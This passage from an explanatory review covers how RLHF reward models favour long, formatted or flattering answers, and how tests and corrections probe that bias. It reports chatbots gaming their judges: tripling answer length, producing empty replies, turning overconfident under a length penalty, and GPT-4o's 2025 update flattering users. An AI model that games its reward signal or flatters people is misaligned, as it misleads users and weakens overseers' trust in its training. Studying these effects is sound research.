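| Helpfulness first, then Bradley–Terry with strength | 93.7% |

The researchers conclude that the format makes little difference as long as the judge uses everything raters recorded, including how strong their preferences were. The gap between 92.7% and 93.0% is certainly too small to matter, since the last judge's score moved by 0.4 points when they retrained it without 42 prompts that might overlap with the benchmark. RewardBench also tests only whether a judge can pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, so it can't show the benefit of ratings that record how good each answer is.

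The gain from combining the two kinds of label is also small, but some evidence suggests that the choices added information. Converting the old ratings into choices and using those in the second stage gave a score of 92.9%, which was no improvement.

### HelpSteer3 and the return of length

A judge fitted to HelpSteer2 led RewardBench in June 2024 with 92.0%, and an adjusted version of the combined judge led it that October with 94.1%. By May 2025 the best judges exceeded 95%, and Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, had stopped using the benchmark. They also cited earlier work showing that formatting revealed the better answer to some of the benchmark's mathematics questions.

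They then used RM-Bench, a harder test in which the worse answer may differ from the better one by a single wrong word. The October 2024 winner scored 70.7%, while their own best judges scored 82.4%, or 85.5% for one that writes critiques and averages 32 verdicts. Only part of the gain came from the new data, since a judge trained on the old HelpSteer2 choices but starting from a newer Llama model scored 77.3%.

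HelpSteer3-Preference records only choices between responses, without rating scales. It contains 40,476 pairs, some involving code and some with prompts in 13 languages other than English. Over 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part. Raters of scientific answers needed a relevant degree, and raters of code needed experience as software engineers.

The preferred answers were longer than the rejected ones by 9% for general prompts, 11% for science, 19% for code and 4% for prompts in languages other than English. Wang and colleagues trained an English judge on the first three groups and a multilingual judge on the fourth. When both answers were concise, each judge picked the correct one about 85% of the time. When the wrong answer was longer, the English judge's accuracy fell to 60% and the multilingual judge's to 78%.

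The difference grew much larger when they trained chatbots against these judges. On one set of difficult prompts, the original chatbot's answers averaged 3,020 characters. The average rose to 10,203 after training against the English judge and to 3,558 with the October 2024 winner, but fell slightly to 2,946 with the multilingual judge. The researchers suspect that the chatbot exploited the preference for longer answers in the English data.

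None of these three judges predicted verbosity, so the lack of a verbosity scale can't by itself explain why only one of them tripled the length. The choices they learned from are a likelier cause, though the English and multilingual data also came from different contractors and used different prompts. A verbosity scale would have let the designers subtract a penalty for verbosity, but its ratings stop at 4. With a weight of −0.4 and predictions that stay within the scale, the penalty could never exceed 1.6 points, and lengthening an answer already at 4 would not increase the penalty.

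## Longer answers after training against a judge

Training against the English HelpSteer3 judge more than tripled the length of a chatbot's answers, an extreme example of a common effect. Researchers had reported since 2020 that RLHF made answers longer, but mostly dismissed this as a side effect of the training algorithm. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) set out to measure how much of the gain from RLHF comes from length.

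RLHF begins with a chatbot that has learned to imitate example answers. The chatbot answers many prompts, and training makes the answers that the judge scores highly more likely. To keep the chatbot from drifting too far, the algorithm usually maximizes

score − β × (Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original chatbot),

so a larger β holds the chatbot closer to where it started.

### Comparing answers of equal length

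Singhal and colleagues used a small Llama model with 7 billion parameters and three datasets of preferred and rejected answers:

- WebGPT has 19,600 comparisons, labelled by people, of answers to open-ended questions.
- Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers from the technical site Stack Exchange, where the answer with more upvotes counts as the better one.
- RLCD has 40,000 pairs of replies in conversations. A language model wrote both replies, with instructions to make one of them worse, so no person compared them.

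For each dataset, they fitted a judge with the Bradley–Terry model and trained a chatbot against it. They then grouped the answers from before and after RLHF by length, in steps of 20 tokens, and calculated how much the average score rose in each group. The weighted average of these rises is the part of the gain that length doesn't explain. If a chatbot had learned only to write more, the average within each group would stay the same, and the overall average would rise because more answers fell into the long, high-scoring groups.

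| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average length before RLHF (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after RLHF | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of score gain within groups of equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

On WebGPT, the only dataset with human labels, length accounts for 98% of the gain. The share is lower on Stack, perhaps partly because a limit of about 256 tokens left its answers little room to get longer.

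The WebGPT figure is based on few answers, because hardly any were of similar length before and after training. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the training with the penalty β three times as large, which kept the average length to 120 tokens. The share of the gain within groups was then 15%. But the gain within groups was about the same in both runs, at 0.03 points with the larger penalty and 0.02 with the standard one, while the total gain was 0.20 with the larger penalty and 0.82 with the standard one. Almost all of the extra gain under the standard penalty therefore came from longer answers.

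This method attributes to length any improvement that comes with a longer answer. If a chatbot adds a correct second reason to an answer, the answer moves to a longer group, and the improvement counts as length. So 98% is an upper limit on the share that padding could account for. The sample answers include both useful additions and padding. When asked which mixture a strong magnet can separate, the original chatbot chose paper and plastic cups. After RLHF, it chose iron and aluminium nails and explained at length why the other options were wrong. Its answer about why adults don't roll out of bed grew from one sentence to seven, and concluded that not rolling out is mostly a matter of choice and comfort.

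### A reward that measured only length

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the judge with a formula that ignores what the answer says:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|.

The reward is highest when the answer has L tokens. For WebGPT, L was 156, so an answer of 78 tokens received a reward of 0.5. Simulated annotators built on OpenAI's language models compared the new answers with the original chatbot's on 500 prompts. The table shows how often the new answers won and their average length in tokens.

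| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RLHF with the learned judge | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| RLHF with the length formula | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length formula, β = 0 | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight original answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

With 500 prompts, each figure has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the learned judge did no better than the formula on any dataset. The judge was fitted to 19,600 comparisons, but on this test it performed about as well as counting tokens.

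Training on length must have changed more than the length of the answers. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight original answers did much worse than the answers trained with the formula, even though it was longer. Singhal and colleagues warn that the simulated annotators may like long answers, but that alone would not explain this difference. The researchers suggest that the penalty set by β pushes the chatbot to lengthen its answers with description, because repetitive padding would take it far from its original behaviour. That fits the poor results on RLCD when β was 0, but they did not test the explanation directly.

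### How a slight preference becomes a large change

The longer answer won only 55.7% of the WebGPT comparisons, yet the judge trained on them gave scores that had a correlation of 0.72 with length among eight answers to the same prompt. On Stack, the longer answer won 59.6% of the time and the judge's correlation with length was 0.55. On RLCD, the figures were 63.1% and 0.67.

Length probably dominated because the judges could learn little else. The WebGPT judge correctly predicted only 61.5% of held-out choices. When Singhal and colleagues tracked the judges through training, the difference between the two answers' scores stayed near zero for most pairs. The judges' confident predictions mostly favoured the longer answer, even when those predictions were wrong.

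Fitting a judge to people's choices also turns their slight preference for longer answers into a consistent one. People chose the shorter answer in 44.3% of the WebGPT pairs, but a Bradley–Terry judge that used only length and had the same preference would score every long answer ln(0.557/0.443) = 0.23 higher than every short one.

Suppose a chatbot writes long answers 10% of the time. People with a slight preference for long answers would pick a long one 11% of the time when choosing between two of its answers. If the judge chooses the best of *n* answers, it picks a long one unless all *n* are short, so the probability of a long answer is 1 − 0.9ⁿ.

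| Candidates (*n*) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chosen answer is long | 10% | 19% | 34% | 57% | 81% | 97% |

The table would be the same if people chose the longer answer 99% of the time, because picking the top score depends only on the order of the scores.

Real judges' scores depend on more than length, so the effect is weaker. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers was 41 tokens above average. If scores rise roughly linearly with length, choosing the highest-scoring of eight would add about 0.72 × 41 = 30 tokens. That would bring the average to about 130, whereas RLHF raised it to 230.

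Training can go further than selection. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard formula for the chatbot that maximizes the score minus the penalty:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(score / β).

An advantage of 0.23 therefore multiplies the odds of a long answer by exp(0.23/β). With β = 1, the factor is 1.26 and the share of long answers rises from 10% to 12%. Singhal and colleagues set β to 0.04, which gives a factor of about 300 and a share of 97%. Their training ran for only 150 to 200 steps and may not have reached this optimum. But in real training the candidates also change. Once long answers are common, the chatbot produces even longer ones, which score higher still. The same pressure led the chatbot trained on AutoJudge's scores to produce empty replies.

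Whether training lengthens answers depends on the judge, not the algorithm. Singhal and colleagues also trained a judge of harmlessness whose scores correlated with length at about −0.3, and training against it did not lengthen answers. DPO, which has no separate judge, lengthened answers on all three main datasets, for example from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT.

Ordinary users' ratings can also carry a slight preference. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and it began to flatter people, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT's users. These users weren't paid raters, so hurried crowdwork can't explain the flattery. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which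 had been limiting flattery, and that users' feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. That trial was unlikely to expose the problem, since it relied on much the same approval as the new reward. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28, three days after completing its release. It calls its explanation an early assessment and doesn't say how much of the flattery came from the clicks alone.

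### What the interventions achieved

Singhal and colleagues tried to stop answers from getting longer by changing the training algorithm to raise β, rescale the scores, subtract a penalty for length or discard long answers. On WebGPT, the versions that worked produced answers averaging 120 to 128 tokens instead of 230, and the simulated annotators rated two of these versions about as good as standard RLHF. But answers were still longer than before RLHF on every dataset, and the judge's scores were always lower than with standard RLHF. Training with the length penalty failed completely on WebGPT and Stack.

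Changing the judge's data had more varied results. The researchers removed pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each difference in length. Without length as a clue, the new WebGPT judge was right only 52.6% of the time, barely better than guessing, so it had learned almost nothing else from the human choices. The Stack judge kept an accuracy of 61.9%. A chatbot trained against it wrote answers of 148 tokens, shorter than before RLHF, and beat the standard version in 57% of comparisons. Balancing hardly helped on RLCD, where the judge's correlation with length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. RLHF can therefore improve answers without lengthening them, but only if the judge can learn something besides length from the data.

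### Whether extra length is extra information

A longer answer may deserve its higher score because it tells the reader more. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, divide quality into two parts:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass.

Desirability is the probability that a judge will accept the answer. It covers qualities such as correctness, consistency and tone, and by definition it doesn't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, measured by conditional entropy, which is roughly how unpredictable the text is given the prompt. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) calls information mass "information density", but it is a total, not an amount per word.

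Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 write different kinds of answers to 805 prompts and then compare them with its ordinary answers. An ordinary answer pasted three times in a row lost more often than it won, and so did long answers full of unrelated detail. Answers with relevant detail won 65.8% of the time, and concise ones only 16.0%. Human judges gave similar verdicts, with win rates of 61.6% for the detailed answers and 10.8% for the concise ones. So neither GPT-4 nor the human judges were rewarding length alone, and at least some of the increase in length under RLHF could be real improvement.

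The split doesn't settle how much, because Hu and colleagues have no separate measure of desirability. They can attribute a longer answer's win to its information and its loss to lower desirability. In one of their examples, someone wants to know whether a tweet is offensive. GPT-4 chose an answer of more than 500 words, while people chose a much shorter one. The long answer contains more information than the question called for, and entropy doesn't measure whether the reader wanted the extra information.

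The same ambiguity affects their results for reward models. All ten models they tested gave the detailed answers the highest average score and the concise ones the lowest. Hu and colleagues call this length bias, but they also say that the detailed answers contain more information and should score higher. People's preference for detail doesn't prove that the detail is useful, either. In an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations made participants more confident without making them better at recognizing right answers.

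Comparing answers of similar length gives firmer evidence. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 write reference answers in five length ranges, each 200 words wide, and compared each answer with the reference in its range. This lowered the detailed answers' win rate in human comparisons from 61.6% to 56.0%, removing about half of their lead over 50%. The researchers also tested Tülu 2, an open chatbot, before and after DPO.

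| Size of Tülu 2 | Gain in win rate from DPO, usual references | Gain, references of similar length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 billion parameters | 4.7 points | 3.2 points |
| 13 billion | 6.5 points | 5.1 points |
| 70 billion | 8.3 points | 7.0 points |

Between 68% and 84% of the gain remains, compared with 2% of the score gain on WebGPT. The measures are very different, since Singhal and colleagues used the score that the chatbot was trained to maximize, where exploitation should be most visible, while Hu and colleagues used GPT-4 as an outside judge. Even so, the results make it hard to generalize from WebGPT. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), from the company DatologyAI, cites Singhal and colleagues for the claim that RLHF improves helpfulness mostly by making answers longer. Experiments with one small model don't support so broad a claim, particularly when more than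 half of the score gain on Stack was unrelated to length.

### Whether answers are still getting longer

The HelpSteer3 results show that training against a judge fitted to recent human choices can still make answers grow longer quickly. But some newer judges are biased against long answers. Fein and colleagues tested whether five reward models would score a correct solution to a school mathematics problem above an incorrect one. The correct solutions averaged 171 words, and wordier versions of them averaged 477. An older model scored the correct solution higher more often when it was wordy. Several newer models, whose developers had selected training data to prevent a preference for long answers, did so less often.

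The evidence on finished chatbots is mixed as well. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* cites 2025 estimates by Epoch AI, a research institute, that answers to benchmark questions were growing longer by a factor of 2.2 a year for ordinary models and 5 for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The figure for reasoning models is poor evidence about judges of answer quality, because developers train these models largely on problems with checkable solutions, and working through more steps can help to solve them.

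Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, measured only the text that users see. They gave 76 models 304 prompts that need very short answers, such as who wrote *1984*, and counted the characters beyond a minimal sufficient answer. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, had the lowest typical excess, at 23 characters, while GPT-5.2 had 87. Across the 57 models with known release dates, the correlation between date and excess was 0.21. It would have to exceed about 0.26 to be statistically significant in a sample that small, so the upward trend could be chance. The differences between models were much clearer. On one-line coding tasks, a few recent models added only two or three characters.

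Long answers remain common on harder questions. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on legal research, with expert reference answers that average 536 words. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged about 2,320, and only one model wrote less than the experts. The extra text was mostly headings, background and step-by-step treatment of undisputed points. The benchmark doesn't compare models before and after RLHF, so it can't show whether training against a judge caused this style.

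Length was an imperfect sign of quality. More accurate models tended to write more, with a Spearman correlation of about 0.7, but GPT-5.5 had the second-highest accuracy with answers of about 990 words, less than half the length of Claude Sonnet 4.6's.

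## Testing judges with rewritten answers

Singhal and colleagues trained a judge on the WebGPT comparisons, and its scores for answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.72 with length. This correlation can't show that length caused the high scores, because longer answers may also contain more facts or lists, or have a more confident tone, and the judge could be rewarding any of these.

Suppose a judge gives one point for each correct fact and ignores length. If long answers contain five correct facts on average and short ones three, the long answers will score two points higher on average, even though adding empty words to an answer would not raise its score. Differences in content can also hide an effect of length. If another judge gives long answers an extra point, but they contain one fewer correct fact on average, length and score will look unrelated.

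To test directly whether length affects a judge's scores, researchers can change only the length of an answer and have the judge score both versions. Researchers tested ADEM in a similar way by reversing or repeating the words in replies, but few chatbots would write such replies. Language models can now make more realistic changes.

### Rewriting twice

A language model that rewrites an answer may also make changes nobody asked for. *RATE* (2024) gives an example from a test of whether starting a text with a vowel affects a judge's score. The judge gave −7.6 to a text that started with a vowel and contained typos. The language model rewrote the text so that it no longer started with a vowel, but also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing these two scores would suggest that an opening vowel lowers the score by two points.

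The remedy is to rewrite the rewrite. The new version starts with a vowel again, but the typos don't come back. It also scored −5.6, so the opening letter had made no difference. The test therefore ignores the original text and averages

score(rewrite with the feature) − score(rewrite without it)

over many texts. Producing both rewrites for 25,000 film reviews cost about $60.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used this method to test how judges respond to five features: length, list structure, jargon, flattery (agreeing too readily with the user) and vagueness. For each feature, GPT-4o answered 100 questions, rewrote its answers to add more of the feature, then rewrote those versions to remove it again. The judges compared the two rewrites.

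One question asked how researchers in natural language processing have studied the generation of clarification questions. The two rewrites went roughly like this:

| Specific answer | Vague answer |
| --- | --- |
| Dialogue systems ask such questions when information is ambiguous or incomplete. BERT and GPT models made them fit the context better, and developers can train these models further on ambiguous dialogues. | The topic is a "multifaceted research area". Eight headings follow, including "Data Utilization", "Diverse Applications" and "Prospective Trajectories", each with a general remark. |
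| People preferred this answer | The judge preferred this answer |

### How often judges and people disagreed

The researchers tested four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the Skywork dataset, which pools about 80,000 pairs of answers from several sources, including HelpSteer2. They also prompted three general-purpose models to act as judges. Three people compared each pair of rewrites, and the researchers used the majority's choice.

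Bharadwaj and colleagues define a judge's skew as the share of pairs in which it prefers the version with more of the feature. For N pairs,

skew = (number of pairs where the altered version scores higher) / N.

The ideal skew is the share of pairs in which people prefer the altered version. This isn't necessarily 50%, because people may have good reason to prefer that version.

Their other measure, the miscalibration rate, is the share of pairs in which the judge's choice differs from the majority's. Skew alone can miss this disagreement. If a judge and a group of people each prefer the flattering version in half the pairs, their skews are equal even if they disagree on every pair.

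The reward models came closest to people on list structure. They preferred the more structured version in 89.5% of pairs, about as often as people did, and disagreed with the majority in only about 13%. The other features went worse:

- **Length:** The reward models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, people in 33.7%.
- **Jargon:** The reward models preferred the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, people in 20.9%. They disagreed in over half the pairs. Choosing at random at the same two rates would produce disagreement in 49%, so the reward models seem to have had no idea which technical answers people would like.
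- **Vagueness:** The reward models preferred the vague version in about 61% of pairs, far more often than people did, and again disagreed with them in over half.
- **Flattery:** The reward models preferred the flattering version slightly less often than people, who chose it about half the time. They still disagreed in 40.6% of pairs. The prompted judges preferred flattery in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs.

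Some of this disagreement comes from noise in the human verdicts. The published agreement rates imply that all three raters agreed on only 14 of 89 length pairs and 19 of 85 flattery pairs. Three people choosing at random would all agree on a quarter of the pairs, or about 22 and 21. The overall preference for shorter answers is more reliable than the verdict on any one pair, because it averages over all of them. Raters agreed most often on vagueness, with 56 unanimous verdicts in 98 pairs, but because those questions required expertise, the raters were the researchers themselves, who knew what the study was looking for.

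### What the training data had rewarded

The rewritten pairs also help show whether raters liked a feature itself or something that came with it. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one answer had a list, raters preferred that answer 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%.

When people compared rewrites, they liked lists even more than this, so they seem to like lists for their own sake. But they chose the version with jargon in only about a fifth of pairs, so jargon's slight advantage in the training data probably came from something that tends to appear with it, such as expertise. This assumes that the workers who compared the rewrites had similar tastes to the people who rated the training data.

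On average across the five features, the difference in the amount of a feature between two rewrites had a correlation of 0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models can exaggerate slight patterns in their training data. The evidence is indirect, because all four reward models learned from the same dataset and the study did not compare them with one trained on balanced data.

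### Adding counterexamples

The researchers then tried to correct the reward models with more training. They took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer. They left the preferred answer unchanged, so only the rejected answer had the feature. They used between 500 and 1,000 of these counterexamples for each feature.

The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

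| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| List structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Flattery | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |

The extra training clearly improved the reward models' agreement with people only for jargon and vagueness. After the length training, the models chose long answers less often, but their agreement with people hardly rose. For list structure, their choices had matched people's from the start, and the extra training probably reduced that agreement. The counterexamples train a reward model to penalize a feature, but the aim is usually for it to ignore the feature or favor it as much as people do.

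Accuracy on RewardBench stayed about the same. Training on length, jargon and vagueness together also worked, though it lowered the RewardBench score by about 0.9 points. But GPT-4o wrote both the counterexamples and the test pairs from similar instructions, so the reward models may partly have learned to recognize what GPT-4o writes when asked to be vague. The study doesn't test them on vague answers from other sources.

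### When the wrong answer looks better

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of about 1,300 prompts that tests judges with controlled rewrites. GPT-4o wrote most of the answers, both right and wrong, so a judge can't do well just by recognizing the stronger chatbot. In one example, a judge gave 4.48 to a correct statement that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. It gave 4.47 to the same statement with "superposition" wrongly replaced by "entanglement", and 4.66 when the wrong version had an extra clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics.

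Each answer comes in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings. The benchmark compares every version of the right answer with every version of the wrong one.

| | Wrong answer concise | Wrong answer detailed | Wrong answer formatted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Right answer concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Right answer detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
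| **Right answer formatted** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

A judge that always chose the more elaborate style, and guessed when the styles matched, would score 100% on the easy comparisons, 50% on the normal ones and 0% on the hard ones. Its average would be 50%, the same as for a judge that always guessed, so the average alone can't reveal a preference for style.

| Judge | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
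| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 92.1% | 80.0% | 54.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% |

The judge in the first row had the best average in 2024 but did worse than guessing on the hard comparisons. SOLAR did better on the hard comparisons than on the easy ones, which suggests it preferred plain answers. A high score on the hard comparisons is therefore good evidence only if the easy score is high too.

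The last three rows come from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which used people and language models to select 26 million training pairs. The 40M version also learned from discarded pairs with their preferences reversed. The other two learned from the same 26 million pairs but started from different language models. Their hard scores differ by 16 points, so clean data doesn't fully explain the results.

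These judges remain unusual, and *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) still describes the series as the state of the art in robustness to length and formatting. In *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), five reward models scored between 44.6% and 60.0% on the hard comparisons. The best of them, a small Skywork-V2 model, scored only 22.9% on another set of pairs, drawn from public votes, in which style conflicts with the voters' choice.

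Scores vary widely among judges that write out their reasoning. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports that its best judge, which uses a 27-billion-parameter model, averages 91.5% over all nine comparisons. The 4-to-8-billion-parameter judges in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (November 2026) average between 66% and 76%.

RM-Bench also provides evidence on whether a separate verbosity scale keeps length from affecting the other scores. Liu and colleagues tested Nemotron-340B, an Nvidia judge that scores correctness and verbosity separately. Its correctness scores distinguished right answers from wrong ones on safety prompts, but the scores for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily on mathematics and code.

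### Shortcuts in the benchmark

RM-Bench controls style, but most benchmarks don't. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) looked for surface features that predict the preferred answer in RewardBench 2, the successor to RewardBench. A language model read examples without their labels and proposed patterns, such as whether an answer has more than 300 words, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false. The researchers kept a pattern if it predicted the label in one part of the data and again in another.

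They measured each pattern by its odds ratio, the odds of a label among answers with the feature divided by the odds among answers without it. An odds ratio of 1 means the feature doesn't help predict the label.

| Part of RewardBench 2 | Surface feature | Label it predicts | Odds ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety | Refusal phrase after a request about personal information | Preferred | 161 |
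| Safety | Apologetic words | Preferred | 25.5 |
| Math | "let me help you solve this step by step" | Preferred | 22.7 |
| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.39 |
| Focus | More than three bullet points | Rejected | 6.11 |
| Factuality | Markdown headings | Preferred | 2.83 |

Of the answers that contained apologetic words, 89% were preferred, which is odds of about 8.1. Dividing by the odds ratio of 25.5 gives odds of 0.32 for answers without them, so only about 24% of those were preferred. The odds ratio of 161 is less precise because nearly every answer with that feature was preferred, and the ratio grows without limit as the number of exceptions approaches zero.

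A judge could use such a feature to pass a held-out test, just as the length-only judge could use length. Suppose that in 80% of safety pairs only the better answer apologizes, in 5% only the worse one does, and in the other 15% both or neither do. A judge trained on such pairs could prefer apologies and guess when the answers don't differ. It would be right in 80% + 7.5% = 87.5% of pairs, in both training and testing, without reading what the user asked for.

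Refusing a dangerous request is often the right answer, so good answers to such requests often contain apologies. But 157 of RM-Bench's prompts sound alarming and are harmless, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. Refusing these is wrong, and a judge that relied on apologies would choose the refusal.

Some shortcuts in a benchmark work against the habits judges pick up in training. The three datasets that Singhal and colleagues used slightly favoured longer answers, whereas in the Focus part of RewardBench 2 long answers tend to be the rejected ones. A judge would lose points there by favouring long answers and gain them simply by favouring short ones.

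Ravuru and Srivastava did not test any judge on RewardBench 2, so their odds ratios show which shortcuts are available but not whether a judge uses them. On other tasks, they edited surface features out of texts and checked whether a classifier's predictions changed. When the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, the classifier BERT depended on nine of ten predictive features, while RoBERTa, a similar model, depended on only six. They also tested BERT on two collections of reviews, where they could test five features in one and eight in the other. None of these features had a significant effect on its predictions, although their odds ratios averaged about 5.

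Published scores are weak evidence that judges benefit from the shortcuts in RewardBench 2. The standard Skywork-V2 judge based on Llama 3.1 scored 98.4% on Focus and 96.7% on Safety, where Ravuru and Srivastava found dozens of features that predicted the label. It scored 66.2% on following precise instructions, where none of their 95 candidate features did. But it may have scored lower there because precise instructions are harder to check.

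### What else a rewrite changes

Rewriting twice cancels side effects that remain in both versions, such as corrected typos, but not changes in content that appear and disappear with the feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues told GPT-4o to make answers longer and change nothing else, which is hard to do. In their example, the longer version of a sentence about the benefits of exercise adds jogging, a minimum of 30 minutes a day and the stress hormone cortisol. A judge that prefers the longer version may be responding to the added information.

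The two versions used to test vagueness also differ in content, because GPT-4o was instructed to cover a wider range of topics in the vague version and to go deeper into a single topic in the other. A judge may therefore prefer the vague version for its broader coverage.

RM-Bench has a similar problem. In its chat section, GPT-4o shortened the detailed correct answers from an average of 351 tokens to 40. Some hard comparisons therefore pair a brief correct summary with a wrong answer about ten times as long, and a reader might reasonably prefer the longer answer for its other content, despite one mistake. A summary of a wrong answer could also leave out the mistake. The problem is smaller for code, where the correct answers shrank only from 628 tokens to 503.

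Developers can check whether a rewrite kept what matters. In the sentence task, Ravuru and Srivastava found that 94 of 100 accepted edits preserved the correct label. Answers to open questions have no such label, so people would have to judge whether the two versions are equally good apart from their style.

Comparing the judge with people on the same pair avoids part of the difficulty. People can also mark down a rewrite that removes something useful, so a disagreement still shows that the judge's preferences differ from theirs. It doesn't show which difference between the texts is responsible. In the example about clarification questions, the vague answer has eight headings and the specific one is ordinary prose. The reward models strongly preferred structured answers, so the headings may explain why they favored the vague answer, whatever effect its vagueness had.

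## Correcting a judge for length and other surface features

The counterexamples that Bharadwaj and colleagues added to the training data made reward models choose long answers less often, but hardly improved the models' agreement with people. Developers have tried many other corrections and usually report that they worked. Lamparth and colleagues argue that the usual evidence can't show this. A chatbot trained with a judge corrected for one surface feature may pick up a different bad habit, which they call reward bias substitution.

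### A length penalty that made a chatbot overconfident

In their main experiment, they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chatbot from Meta, with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to each prompt. The reward was the score from a Skywork-V2 judge minus a penalty for length:

reward = score − λ × tokens / 100.

They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and trained four chatbots at each value.

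| | No penalty | Largest penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the chatbot states | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (general-knowledge questions) | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, stayed the same, and a sycophancy test showed no significant change. RLHF without the penalty did not change confidence or TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty caused the damage, not RLHF in general.

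Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the length penalty led the chatbot to seek higher scores by sounding confident instead of by writing more. Judges do tend to score confident answers higher. But hedges take up words, so the chatbot might have dropped them just to shorten its answers, even if confidence had no effect on the judge's scores. Training on the penalty alone would distinguish between these explanations. Neither explains why the chatbot got more answers wrong. Shorter answers may have directly caused these errors by leaving it less room to work towards an answer.

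### Why a fixed test can't reveal substitution

Suppose a judge's score is aL + bC, where L is the length of an answer and C is how confident it sounds, both in standard deviations from the original chatbot's average. The developers estimate *a* on a set of test answers and subtract aL. On those answers, the corrected score no longer depends on length, and its weight on confidence is still *b*. But a chatbot trained against the judge will write different answers, and the correction may not work as well on them.

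The formula given earlier for the chatbot that maximizes the score minus the penalty shows what happens. If L and C are normally distributed in the original chatbot's answers, with a correlation of *r*, training shifts their averages by

shift in L = (a + br) / β and shift in C = (b + ar) / β.

Take a = b = β = 1 and r = −0.5, so that longer answers tend to hedge more.

| | Shift in length | Shift in confidence |
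| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the correction | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| After the correction | −0.5 | +1.0 |

The correction doubles the rise in confidence, although the judge's weight on confidence never changed. Longer answers contain more hedging, so the reward for length had been limiting the rise, and the correction removed that limit. The term "redirected pressure" is therefore slightly misleading here.

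The correlation *r* belongs to the chatbot, not to the test answers. Lamparth and colleagues use this to prove that no fixed test can certify a correction. They hold the judge, the correction and the test answers constant and change only the chatbot that training starts from. Four starting chatbots lead to four outcomes:

- **Success:** quality rises and no other surface feature moves.
- **Contaminated success:** quality rises, but another surface feature moves too.
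- **Substitution:** another surface feature moves and quality doesn't rise.
- **Overcorrection:** quality falls and no other surface feature moves.

Every statistic computed on the test answers is the same in all four cases, even if the testers know each answer's true quality. The testers therefore can't use accuracy on RewardBench or RM-Bench to tell the outcomes apart.

According to a second theorem, comparing the answers of chatbots trained with and without the correction is enough to tell the four outcomes apart. This is almost true by definition, since changes in those answers define the outcomes. In practice, testers have to estimate quality and can check only the features they think of. The definitions are also strict because they count changes in either direction, so a length correction that also happened to reduce flattery would be a contaminated success.

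### When substitution should not occur

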